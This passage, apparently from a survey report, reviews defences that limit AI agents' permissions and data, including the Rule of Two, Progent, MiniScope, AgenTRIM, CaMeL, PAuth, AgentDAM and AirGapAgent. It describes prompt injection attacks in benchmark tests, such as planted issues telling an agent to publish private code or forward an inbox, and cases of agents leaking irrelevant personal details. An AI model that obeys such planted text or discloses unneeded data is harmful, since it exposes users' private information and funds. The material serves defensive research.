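In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects that the Rule of Two treats an agent as safe if it handles untrusted input and can change state but has no access to private data. A hostile web page might still cause such an agent to overwrite a public document. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it does not cover excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted material satisfies the rule even if it can delete every record a company has. An agent that answers strangers'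 emails from the user's inbox may break the rule even if it has only the access its task needs. An operator therefore has to apply both the Rule of Two and least privilege. Spain's data protection authority has also used the Rule of Two.

Read permissions can be harmful in combination even when nobody plants an instruction. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant that combines calendar entries, locations, emails and contacts to infer a relationship that no single source disclosed. They compare ten families of security mechanism and find none that limits the total information an agent may combine for a given task. Two families, which track where information came from and where it may go, help in part. This is a serious gap for data minimisation because each item can pass a necessity test even if together they reveal something the task never required.

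### Permissions spread over several agents

Dangerous combinations can also arise when no single agent holds all the permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for them on paper before an organisation deploys its agents. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents.

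Counting every shared file would connect almost everything, so Parisel keeps only influences that span distant or sensitive parts of the organisation. The model arranges the organisation as a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, broad divisions at depth 1 and departments below them. The distance between two resources is

*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In Parisel's example, two sensitive resources in different parts of the finance department have *D* = 2 and *F* = 1.75, which gives a distance of about 0.055. A finance resource and an engineering resource have only the operations division in common, so *D* = 1 and the distance rises to about 0.22. The organisation chooses a threshold and ignores influences below it.

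A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

1. No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a limit the organisation sets.
2. The organisation has explicitly authorised every influence that reaches the threshold.
3. No group of agents can combine approval and access, or resources from areas that policy keeps apart, in ways the model forbids.

The example shows what the last condition adds. One agent writes wire transfers and also writes to a queue that authorises software signing. Another agent reads the queue and can read an engineering release manifest, which entries in the queue can unlock. Both agents stay within the distance limit of 0.5, and the organisation has authorised the influence between them. They still fail the last condition because the agent that can approve the access can also influence the agent that would use it. Parisel's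 model also rules out the reverse arrangement, in which an agent seeking access can shape the evidence read by the agent that decides.

The result is a warning that the arrangement needs review, since a path in the model doesn't prove that data or commands ever travel along it. The model also leaves out time, the order of events and conditional approvals. It assigns zero distance between reading a record and deleting it, so it cannot replace an ordinary check of each agent's permissions. Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and does not report a test on a real one.

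### When the need changes during a task

A list of the permissions an AI system needs may soon be out of date, because its tasks change. The coding assistant in the GitHub example summarises issues, then has to fix a failing build, which means writing code. Its next job may involve another repository. A token that covered all three jobs would be too broad for each of them.

The usual answer is just-in-time access, in which the system issues a permission when an action needs it and withdraws it soon afterwards. GitHub's remote server similarly requests further scopes on demand for users who connect through OAuth. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's proof of identity separate from its authority to act. The agent can then identify itself at any time, but it receives authority only after the system has checked the user, the policy and the proposed call.

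Access is hard to withdraw at the right time, because a token may remain valid after the task has finished or expire halfway through. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call may be legitimate as the first step of a task but illegitimate as the fiftieth, after the user has changed the instructions or the agent has passed work to others. They suggest limiting the number of uses and checking again at certain points. But users who tire of too many checks tend to grant broad approvals that the system remembers.

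Just-in-time access also needs a way to check whether the agent really needs the access it requests. If the request alone is enough, an attacker can gain access by planting an instruction that makes the agent ask for it. An agent that has read the hostile issue in the Pacman repository will ask for access to the private repositories, and it may give a plausible reason.

Del Rosario and colleagues avoid much of this problem by having the model write its whole plan before it reads any outside material. Software then grants the tools that each step requires, and planted text can't add a step. The drawback is that the plan is rigid. An agent that discovers an unexpected cause for a failed build may need a new plan, and by then it has read material that could influence that plan.

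### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose to define minimum access as a range within which an agent can move, at a price. They call this elastic least privilege. It has five parts:

- The baseline is the small amount of authority the agent always holds.
- The envelope is the most it can acquire unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling forbids certain operations and combinations altogether, including the three properties in the Rule of Two.
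- A lease sets a time limit on each permission above the baseline.
- The budget is an allowance that those permissions use up for as long as the agent holds them, and that refills over time.

The issuer, a program outside the model, grants and withdraws the credentials. The agent sees how much of its budget each option would use and can return a permission early to save budget. If the agent repeatedly needs the same extra permission across tasks, the owner considers adding it to the baseline.

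The price depends partly on what the permission allows. In the paper's example, reading costs 1 unit a minute, writing 3 and administering 9. The issuer multiplies this by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session would have after the request. For the three properties in the Rule of Two, the multiplier works out as follows:

| Properties in the session | φ | 1/(1 − φ) | Cost of one extra read permission |
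|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 unit a minute |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 units a minute |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 | 3 units a minute |
| All three | 1 | No finite value | Refused |

The issuer checks the ceiling before it calculates a price, so an agent cannot get the third property, whatever its budget. If there are several forbidden combinations, the one the agent is closest to completing sets φ. If an organisation accepted Willison's objection and also forbade combining untrusted input with external action, an agent that reads public issues would already hold half of a forbidden pair, and its multiplier would be 2 instead of 1.5.

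A session keeps its properties after a permission ends. An agent that has read private code may have it in its context, so the session still counts as having sensitive data until the agent discards that context.

The failing build shows how the prices might affect an agent's choices. The assistant reads public issues as part of its baseline, so the session starts with one property and a multiplier of 1.5. Permission to read the public project's code costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds the power to act externally, which raises the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together then cost (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. If the agent asks for write access separately, a surcharge for repeated requests raises this to about 14. An agent that reads for six minutes and then holds both permissions for six more spends 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14, or 93 units. If it had requested both for 20 minutes at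 the start, it would have spent 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

In a second example, a planted issue tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute, and the surcharge helps raise its budget use from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth repository. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. It runs out after the agent has held the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, and the issuer withdraws them all. The agent also tries twice to open a public pull request, the second time about 15 minutes after losing the private repositories. The ceiling blocks both attempts because the session would have all three properties.

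The ceiling prevented the leak in this example, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could hold and for how long. In general, the extra authority an agent holds, multiplied by the time it holds it, cannot exceed the starting budget plus refills and any additions the owner approves. An agent that starts with a full budget can use at most 600 + 5 × 60, or 900 units, in an hour. At a multiplier of 3, that is enough for read access to five private repositories for the whole hour, before any surcharge. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this bound limits exposure rather than harm, since an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. They advise operators to forbid permissions whose misuse nobody could undo, or to require approval for each use.

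These limits hold only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer. A forgotten token in a settings file would not count towards the ceiling. Somebody also has to label the tools correctly, because the ceiling cannot block external communication through a tool labelled internal. The rules can also hinder legitimate work. A developer who wants an agent to read public issues and then move private code into a public project would need an exception from the owner, or a trusted process that prepares clean input for a separate session.

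Elastic least privilege is a proposal that has not been trialled. The timings above come from a short simulation whose settings the researchers chose to make the mechanism visible. The idea of pricing access dates back to at least 2004, when a report by the JASON advisory group proposed risk tokens for people who handle intelligence. Some later schemes relied on employees saving their budgets to avoid an audit. An agent lacks that incentive, and it may ignore the prices or save budget by leaving the task unfinished.

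Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing agents under four conditions: with no information about privilege, with an instruction to prefer less privilege, with visible prices but no enforcement, and with visible prices and an enforced budget. If visible prices alone reduced excess access without lowering the task completion rate, they would be easy to add to existing systems. If only the enforced budget worked, the benefit would come from enforcement.

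## Experiments that withhold tools and permissions

Researchers have tested several limits on an agent's access that are simpler than elastic least privilege. In most tests, they give the agent an ordinary task, plant a hostile instruction in something it will read, and compare the results with and without the limit.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments in which an agent can read and change data. The benchmark pairs every ordinary task with every attack goal in the same environment:

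| Environment | Tools | Tasks | Attack goals | Pairs | Example of an attack goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |
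| Total | | 97 | 27 | 629 | |

The benchmark scores an agent on its task completion rate without an attack, its task completion rate under attack, and the attack success rate. Under attack, a task counts as complete only if the agent finishes it correctly and without harmful side effects. Ordinary code calculates the scores by inspecting the environment afterwards, because a language model acting as judge might also follow the planted instruction. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a later, larger version with over 900 pairs.

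The standard attack tells the agent that it must do an important task before the original one. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of pairs when the attacker knew the names of the user and the model, and in about 23% when the attacker guessed either name wrong. The success rate reached 92% in the Slack environment, where the attacker controls much of what the agent reads, but one Travel attack that required two unrelated harmful actions never worked.

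Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside material, the model lists the tools the task needs, and the host withholds the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. Many of the tasks only require reading, while the attacks require the agent to send or change something.

In 17% of the pairs, however, the tools the task needs are also enough for the attack. If the filter stopped every other attack, and these succeeded at the usual rate of about 48%, the overall rate would be 0.17 × 0.48, or about 8%. The measured 7.5% is close to this, which suggests that the filter stopped nearly every attack that can be stopped by withholding tools. To stop the rest, a system has to limit how the agent uses each tool.

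A fixed list also fails when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need. In a long session, an attacker could plant instructions for the agent to wait until a later task gives it access to the tool the attack needs. AgentDojo did not test this attack because each session contained a single task.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

Progent limits both the tools and the arguments an agent may use. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the rules, while ordinary code checks every call against them and blocks anything that no rule allows. Their main example starts with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

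1. The model writes a first rule from the user's request alone. It allows only a search for emails with that sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack. The model proposes rules for three more tools. This expands the agent's access, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient. This takes effect automatically.
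4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the code blocks the call. The agent receives an error message and finishes the original task.

Progent tells an expansion from a narrowing with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the solver finds any call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not, the update is an expansion. The agent's access therefore can't grow without approval, even if planted text misleads the model that writes the rules.

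Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and also to write the rules. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in the task completion rate. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

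The main tests approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. This makes the 1.0% figure more impressive in one way, but it also means that the protection came from GPT-4o's ability to write sensible rules after reading untrusted material, and the solver's guarantee played no part. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could cause such updates to loosen the rules. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks aimed at the updates, which raised the attack success rate only slightly.

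The first set of rules, without later updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. Attack success fell to zero when a person with strong security awareness reviewed the rules and every expansion. Refusing all expansions was the safest automatic setting, but the agent could not have completed Alice's to-do list that way.

*Authority Is Not a String* describes CapScope (2026), a system that limits a coding agent's permissions before the agent can read any text from the project. Sub-agents can receive only permissions that fall within that limit.

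### MiniScope: permissions from existing scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) relies on the OAuth scopes that services already publish instead of having a model write rules. The agent starts with no permissions. It submits a list of the calls it plans to make, and a solver finds the minimal set of scopes that covers them. The user can refuse those scopes or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. The agent never holds the user's real credential. Instead, a checker intercepts each call and attaches the credential only if the call falls within an approved scope.

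The solver sets *x* to 1 for each scope it selects and 0 for the others. It then minimises

Σ cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ

subject to the condition that at least one selected scope covers each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. This calculation is necessary because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, an application can get permission for 24 of the 37 operations in more than one way.

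The solver counts an operation once for each scope that permits it, so the set of scopes with the lowest total is not always the safest. Suppose one scope permits five operations and another permits eight, with three in common, so that together they permit ten. A broader scope permits those ten and two more. The solver would choose the broader scope, because its total is 12 and the pair's is 5 + 8 = 13, even if one of the extra operations deletes the whole calendar. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that they don't discuss whether more than one set can have the lowest total.

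The evaluation used about 2,600 synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It measured how closely the permissions fitted the plan, not how often attacks succeeded. Zhu and colleagues also gave five language models the same plans and lists of scopes, and asked each to choose the minimum scopes needed. The three commercial models matched the solver on 70–83% of requests, and the two open models on 20–34%. For plans involving several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 12% more operations than the solver's on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's permitted 47% more. These results are a reason for caution about letting a model write the limits. The researchers also used the solver to identify six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more access than their tools needed.

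However, the solver finds the minimum permissions for the agent's plan, which may differ from what the user asked for. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so the solver correctly returns full Gmail access as the minimum. Only the user can notice the problem. The user refuses access and the task ends, so the attack fails, but the reply isn't sent either.

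### AgenTRIM: tools for the current step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) narrows the set of tools available to an agent at every step. It first finds out which tools the agent actually has. Software searches the agent's code for tools, prompts the agent to use each one, and checks the record of what happened. Across 500 test configurations, it missed 0.3% of the tools and reported none that didn't exist. This helps operators, who can't withdraw a tool they don't know about.

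The system then labels tools that make lasting changes as high-risk and read-only tools as low-risk. At each step it looks at the calls the agent proposes:

- If all of them are low-risk, the agent keeps every low-risk tool.
- If all of them are high-risk, the agent gets only the tools it proposed.
- If the agent proposes both kinds, it gets the low-risk tools and has to ask again for the others.

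A separate language model must also approve each high-risk call. It sees a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.

Betser and colleagues compared defences on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 task-attack pairs, and AgenTRIM had the lowest attack success rate. It also completed more tasks than the undefended agent, both with and without an attack. Betser and colleagues took the results for Progent and other rival systems from the original papers, so differences in models or test settings may explain part of the gap. They also report that Progent clearly reduced the number of tasks completed, whereas Shi and colleagues report little or no reduction.

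It is hard to tell how much of this protection came from withholding tools. If planted text leads an agent to propose only a payment, the second rule makes the payment tool available. The approving model then has to stop the payment, which makes it a compensating control. The summary that model receives draws on the results of earlier calls, so hostile text might reach it too. AgenTRIM also divides the work into short steps, which could have raised the task completion rate regardless of the filter.

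### Risk-aware causal gating

Iyer and Babu leave less of the decision to the model. In their system, risk-aware causal gating, developers specify in advance what each tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is, and which fact must be established before an agent may use it. Software searches for a route from the task's current state to its goal and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. It hides a risky tool until the required fact is established. The host must also reject calls to hidden tools.

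They built their own benchmark, with 100 tools and 182 tasks, and first tested a scripted agent that obeyed a planted instruction whenever the necessary tool was visible. The attacks covered 80 of the tasks, with three versions of the planted text for each. At the chosen settings, every method completed all the ordinary tasks:

| Tools the agent can see | Average number of risky tools visible per step | Attack success rate |
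|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those whose required inputs are available | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those on a short route to the goal, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those allowed by risk-aware causal gating | 0.18 | 0% |

Keyword matching hid about 90% of the risky tools from this obedient agent but stopped none of the attacks. A shorter list helps only if it leaves out the tool the attacker wants, so the number of tools removed is a poor measure of protection.

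The gating system chooses the route with the lowest total of steps plus a penalty for risk. A high-risk tool counts as 4λ extra steps, where the operator sets λ. At λ = 0.5, the system takes at most two extra steps to avoid such a tool. It therefore chose some dangerous shortcuts, which the gate then blocked, and the tasks failed. At the default of λ = 2, it takes up to eight extra steps, and the failures disappeared.

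Iyer and Babu repeated the attacks with seven commercial and open models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. Without the gate, every model made the harmful call in exactly 25% of 240 trials. With the gate, none did, and all the tasks that needed a risky tool still succeeded. The rate was identical across models because of the benchmark's design, in which the route that ignored risk exposed a dangerous tool too early in 20 of the 80 tasks. The test also forced models to select a tool where the service supported this, which may have left them little chance to refuse. The experiment therefore confirms that a model can't use a tool the host withholds, but it provides little evidence of how often real attacks would succeed.

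The gate also depends on who can establish the facts it requires. When the researchers let planted text forge those facts, attack success returned to 25%. Even without forgery, some facts in the benchmark are weak evidence of permission. For instance, the benchmark treats deletion of an email as approved once the email has been read. The gate would still hide the delete tool during a summary task because summarising doesn't require deletion, but a real deployment would need better evidence that the user had agreed.

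### When the task needs the dangerous tool

An agent that pays bills needs the payment tool, so the tool cannot be withheld. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they could restrict which tools an agent received but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised.

CaMeL keeps the agent's tools but restricts how untrusted data can affect their use. As Christodorescu and colleagues explain, the agent first writes a program to carry out the user's request. Software can then check the order of the steps and how data moves between them. Suppose a user asks an agent to send some notes to the address in a calendar entry. The program looks up the entry, extracts the address and sends the notes. Text planted in the entry can't add a payment to the program, but it can supply a false address. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each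 value came from, and a rule can keep addresses from untrusted sources out of the recipient field.

This approach protects against some attacks that use only the tools a task needs, which AgentDojo's simple filter could not do. But it requires developers to rebuild the agent, and Betser and colleagues found that it had a very low task completion rate along with its low attack success rate. Christodorescu and colleagues add that it assumes each tool has a clear meaning. An agent that controls a browser through clicks and keystrokes has no separate "send payment" tool to restrict. They describe ceLLMate, which instead applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites.

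PAuth checks the values in each call against the user's request. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase receives the request and uses its own language model to work out that it should expect a payment to Citi of the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It asks the user before allowing $101, or $100 to anyone else.

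An ordinary spending limit can't do this. Sharma and colleagues point out that a limit of $500 per transaction doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked for $100. They tested PAuth on 100 tasks in an expanded version of AgentDojo. It accepted every legitimate task and blocked all 634 hostile calls, which had altered values, substituted tools or skipped conditions such as a budget limit. The researchers generated these calls deliberately, so the result measures how well the checks work and isn't comparable with Progent's attack success rate.

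PAuth also assumes that the request is unambiguous, that the user has reviewed it carefully, and that each service's model translates it correctly. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to lead to unnecessary questions for the user rather than security breaches. Every service involved also receives the user's whole request. In the example, Chase learns about the user's account at Citi, so the tighter limit on actions somewhat weakens data minimisation.

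### The cost of narrower permissions

The reported loss of completed tasks ranges from none to severe. PAuth and risk-aware causal gating lost none at their chosen settings, though both teams used benchmarks they had built or extended themselves. Progent caused at most a marginal loss across several models when there was no attack. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* tested BlastGuard in an 80-scenario pilot, where it retained 87.5% of legitimate task performance. Betser and colleagues report a much larger loss for CaMeL. The more successful systems usually let the agent gain access during a task or try another approach after a refusal.

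Some false refusals come from confusing permission names. Zhu and colleagues found that Microsoft Outlook's `Mail.ReadWrite` scope does not include everything in `Mail.Read`, although its name suggests that it does. Commercial models usually chose enough permissions to complete a plan, except for multi-step plans in Outlook. Software that compares the actual operations instead of the names avoids this mistake.

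Delay depends mainly on whether the system has to consult another model. For requests involving several applications, MiniScope increased the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. Asking GPT-5 to choose the permissions increased it to 20.5 seconds and cost about six cents more per request. These times don't include the time the user spends answering prompts. Risk-aware causal gating used about 17% more text per task than the version that ignored risk, because it sometimes added a step to establish permission. Both versions used far less text than an agent that received descriptions of all 100 tools.

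User effort is harder to measure. Only 6% of Progent's rule updates were expansions that would need approval. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, and MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of them, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. For one simulated user, asking about each operation separately required about four times as many confirmations. A simulated user who always chose "Always allow" saw only a few prompts at the start, but left the agent with permanent permissions. Real people may behave differently, especially after weeks of prompts.

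Risk-aware causal gating also requires developers to describe every tool's requirements, effects and risk in advance. For the benchmark, two people labelled the tools by hand. MiniScope avoids most of this work by using documentation that services already publish, but it can't be more precise than those services' permission scopes, which usually let an agent send email to anyone.

### From benchmarks to real attackers

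Progent's 1.0% is the share of test pairs in which an attack worked, so an attacker who finds one of those pairs could succeed far more often than that. Shi and colleagues also excluded two Travel attacks that try to make the agent favour one legitimate hotel over another, reasoning that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person in the same way. Such attacks are still a risk for an agent that makes bookings, and limits on tools do little to prevent them.

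Most of Progent's results come from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Those models may need Progent's limits less. On AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 had an attack success rate of only 6.8% without added defences, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. That is a reduction of about 93%, compared with 97% for GPT-4o, but it prevents far fewer attacks. More capable models may also be better at finding unexpected uses for the tools they keep, which these tests did not measure.

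Attack success rates also don't measure how much damage each successful attack does. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* scored damage by the sensitivity of the resource, the type of action, how far the effects spread and the cost of recovery. Two agents with the same 20% attack success rate differed 89-fold on this score. Permission reduction is meant to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so tests that count only successes could miss much of its benefit.

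Short tests also reveal little about access that remains after a task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between checking each call and removing permissions once the agent no longer needs them. A system can check every call correctly and still let its agent accumulate permissions from one task to the next.

These experiments limited what agents could change much more than what they could read. For its AgentDojo tests, Progent allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools regardless of the task, and AgenTRIM by default keeps every read-only tool available when the agent proposes only low-risk calls. An agent under either system may still read private information its task doesn't require and include it in a message it has permission to send.

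## Experiments that give models less data

A user who asks an agent to write a post or fill in a form often supplies an email thread or a chat as background, and only part of it is relevant to the task. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents disclose the rest. The benchmark has 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, and none of them involves an attack on the agent. In one task, the agent has to comment on a proposed code change after reading a conversation between colleagues. The conversation also mentions that one of them will soon be away, which is irrelevant to the comment. A second model checks what the agent types for sensitive details that the task did not require.

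The researchers ran each agent with its normal instructions, then with a privacy instruction that told it to use as little personal data as possible and gave worked examples:

| Model | Tasks with a leak | With the privacy instruction | Tasks completed | With the privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
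| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

Most leaks occurred when the agent had to write something long. One user asked for an anonymous forum post seeking family advice, and the agent pasted in his whole chat with his wife, including names and her employer. The absolute rates are weak evidence about current products, because newer models have replaced all six models tested and an agent that fails most of its tasks has fewer chances to leak.

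Zharmagambetov and colleagues also had GPT-4o filter irrelevant details out of the background text before the agent read it. For a GPT-4o agent that read web pages as text, this reduced leaks from 35.4% to 15.9% of tasks, while the privacy instruction reduced them to 8.1%. Task completion rates were about the same, at 39.0% and 39.8%. This is evidence against removing data first, at least when a language model decides what to remove. Any detail the filter missed went to an agent that had not been told to be careful. The two methods could be combined, but the researchers tested them separately.

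They also asked each model directly whether sharing the sensitive details would be acceptable, and concluded that the answers often overestimate how well an agent protects privacy in practice. GPT-4o's results support this, since it scored 91.5% on the questions but avoided leaks in only 63.8% of tasks. The evidence for the other models is weaker because the paper's comparison table seems to list task completion rates in place of privacy scores. With the privacy scores from the main results, GPT-4 Turbo does almost as well on the tasks as on the questions, and both Llama models do better on the tasks.

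### Withholding data from an agent under attack

The privacy instruction worked well in AgentDAM, where nobody tried to talk the agent out of following it. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) tested an agent against someone who did try. They gave the agent a profile of 26 personal details and one of eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or answering a doctor's questions before an appointment. A third party then asked for one of the details. In the hostile version, which the researchers call context hijacking, the third party also invented a reason for the agent to answer. In one example, the third party claimed that aliens had invaded and that revealing the user's age would help to save the Earth.

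The ordinary agent had the whole profile in its prompt and an instruction to share only what the task required. AirGapAgent divides the work between two models:

1. The user states the task.
2. The first model, the minimiser, reads the task and the profile and selects the details the task needs. It never sees a message from the third party.
3. The second model receives only those details and talks to the third party.
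4. If the third party asks for something else, the system can refer the request to the user.

These results come from the easier part of the test, with 20 of the details and six of the tasks:

| Model | What the agent could see | Private details protected, ordinary question | Private details protected, hostile question | Needed details shared, hostile question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Whole profile | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.2% |
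| Gemini Ultra | Selected details | 97.2% | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 | Whole profile | 93.8% | 31.4% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | Selected details | 97.0% | 86.8% | 88.9% |

A single hostile question defeated the instruction more than half the time. The minimiser also made mistakes, but the attacker could not induce new ones because the minimiser had finished before the conversation began. This helps reconcile the result with AgentDAM. An instruction may prevent more accidental leaks than a poor filter, but removing the data protects it much better against someone trying to obtain it.

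However, the agent lost about a tenth of the details it needed. The minimiser also depended on a precise description of the task. When it received only a broad area, such as "recommend", instead of a request for film ideas, average protection against ordinary questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. Gemini Ultra labelled which details were appropriate to share, which probably favoured the Gemini agents. Some labels were odd, including one that allowed an agent to reveal holiday preferences to a job recruiter on the grounds that the employer might need to plan shifts.

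*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, AgentSandbox, which combines a minimiser with other defences. A permanent agent holds the user's profile and starts a temporary agent for each task. The minimiser decides which parts of the profile the temporary agent receives. A firewall checks the temporary agent's messages to and from outside services, and another filter checks its final response. The system then discards the temporary agent.

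On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentSandbox reduced the attack success rate from 44.4% to 4.3%, averaged over the four environments. The task completion rate without an attack barely changed, from 83.8% to 82.0%. (The paper's text gives the undefended attack success rate as 58.84%, but in its results table that is the average task completion rate under attack.)

This reduction is not good evidence for the minimiser, because Zhang and colleagues compared the complete system with other defences. Many AgentDojo attacks also try to make the agent do something, such as send money, which a shorter profile does little to prevent. In the same comparison, the simple tool filter alone reduced attack success to 8.9%, though it reduced the task completion rate to 71.2%. AirGapAgent is therefore much better evidence for withholding personal data, even though it is older and its tasks are simpler.

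### How much of a prompt a model needs

AirGapAgent's minimiser sometimes removed too much. To find out how much can go without making the answer worse, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, took 533 prompts containing personal details. Some came from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from sets of medical and legal questions. For each detail there were three choices: keep it, generalise it (from "New York" to "a city in the U.S.") or remove it and leave a placeholder. The aim was to

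maximise Priv(τ(*x*; *a*)) subject to Util ≥ γ

where *x* is the original prompt, *a* is the list of choices, τ(*x*; *a*) is the prompt after those choices, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality of the answer. Software searched for the best list in three steps:

1. It tests each detail separately. If the answer fails both when the detail is generalised and when it is missing, the detail stays.
2. It starts from the most private version of the prompt that these tests allow.
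3. If the answer is good enough, the search stops. Otherwise the software creates versions that each reveal one detail a little more, and tries the most private of the untested versions next.

Ten adjustable details allow up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions of a prompt, so the order of the search matters. For conversations, software put the real details back into the answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the result was as good as the answer to the original prompt. For the medical and legal questions, the model had to give the right answer five times in a row.

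In the conversations, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details, needed only a generalised form of another 8.6%, and needed the remaining 5.7% unchanged. The smallest of the nine models, Qwen2.5 0.5B, needed 69.7% of the details unchanged. More capable models seem to work better with missing details, which is useful because they usually run on a company's servers, while a small model can run on the user's own device. On the medical and legal questions, GPT-4.1 could do without 98.0% of the details. This figure is less impressive because a name in an exam question rarely affects the answer, and the researchers used only questions that all nine models consistently answered correctly.

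The search measures how much can be removed from a prompt, but it can't protect a user by itself. It judges each shorter prompt by comparing the new answer with the model's answer to the full prompt, so the provider has already received everything. A practical tool has to predict which details are unnecessary. When Zhou and colleagues asked the models to do this, the models mostly disclosed more than the search had found necessary for GPT-5, often by generalising a detail they could have removed. Models had similar trouble choosing the smallest set of OAuth scopes in the MiniScope tests, and the filter in AgentDAM had to make the same kind of judgement.

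### Booking a medical appointment

Suppose an existing patient asks an agent to book an appointment at a clinic next week about a sore knee. The agent's host has access to the patient's profile and calendar. With placeholders, the model and the clinic don't have to receive the same data, because the host can insert the real values when it submits the form. The three choices might work out like this:

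| Detail | What the model receives | What the clinic receives |
|---|---|---|
| Name and phone number | Drop: placeholders only | Keep |
| Date of birth | Drop: a placeholder only | Keep, if the clinic uses it to find the patient's record |
| Calendar | Generalise: "free Tuesday afternoon or Thursday morning" | Generalise: the chosen time |
| Reason for the visit | Generalise: "knee pain, not urgent" | Generalise: the same words |
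| Medications and family history | Drop | Drop: the doctor can ask at the appointment |
| Home address and social security number | Drop | Drop: an existing patient's booking does not need them |
| Religion, relationship status and hobbies | Drop | Drop |

The model can choose a time and complete the form without learning who the patient is. The host would also need to mask the name on the confirmation page before the model reads it.

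However, a fixed list would soon cause problems. The labels in AirGapAgent marked a home address as inappropriate to share in all eight tasks, including the one about a doctor's appointment, but a clinic registering a new patient may have a good reason to ask for it. The right level of detail also depends on urgency. "Knee pain" is a sensible generalisation for a routine visit, but it could be dangerous if the patient also has a fever and the clinic uses the description to decide who needs to be seen today. In both cases the agent should ask the user.

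The clinic's identity can also reveal information the user has removed. A booking at a fertility clinic strongly suggests the reason for the visit, even if the user leaves it blank.

### Records the agent can still reach

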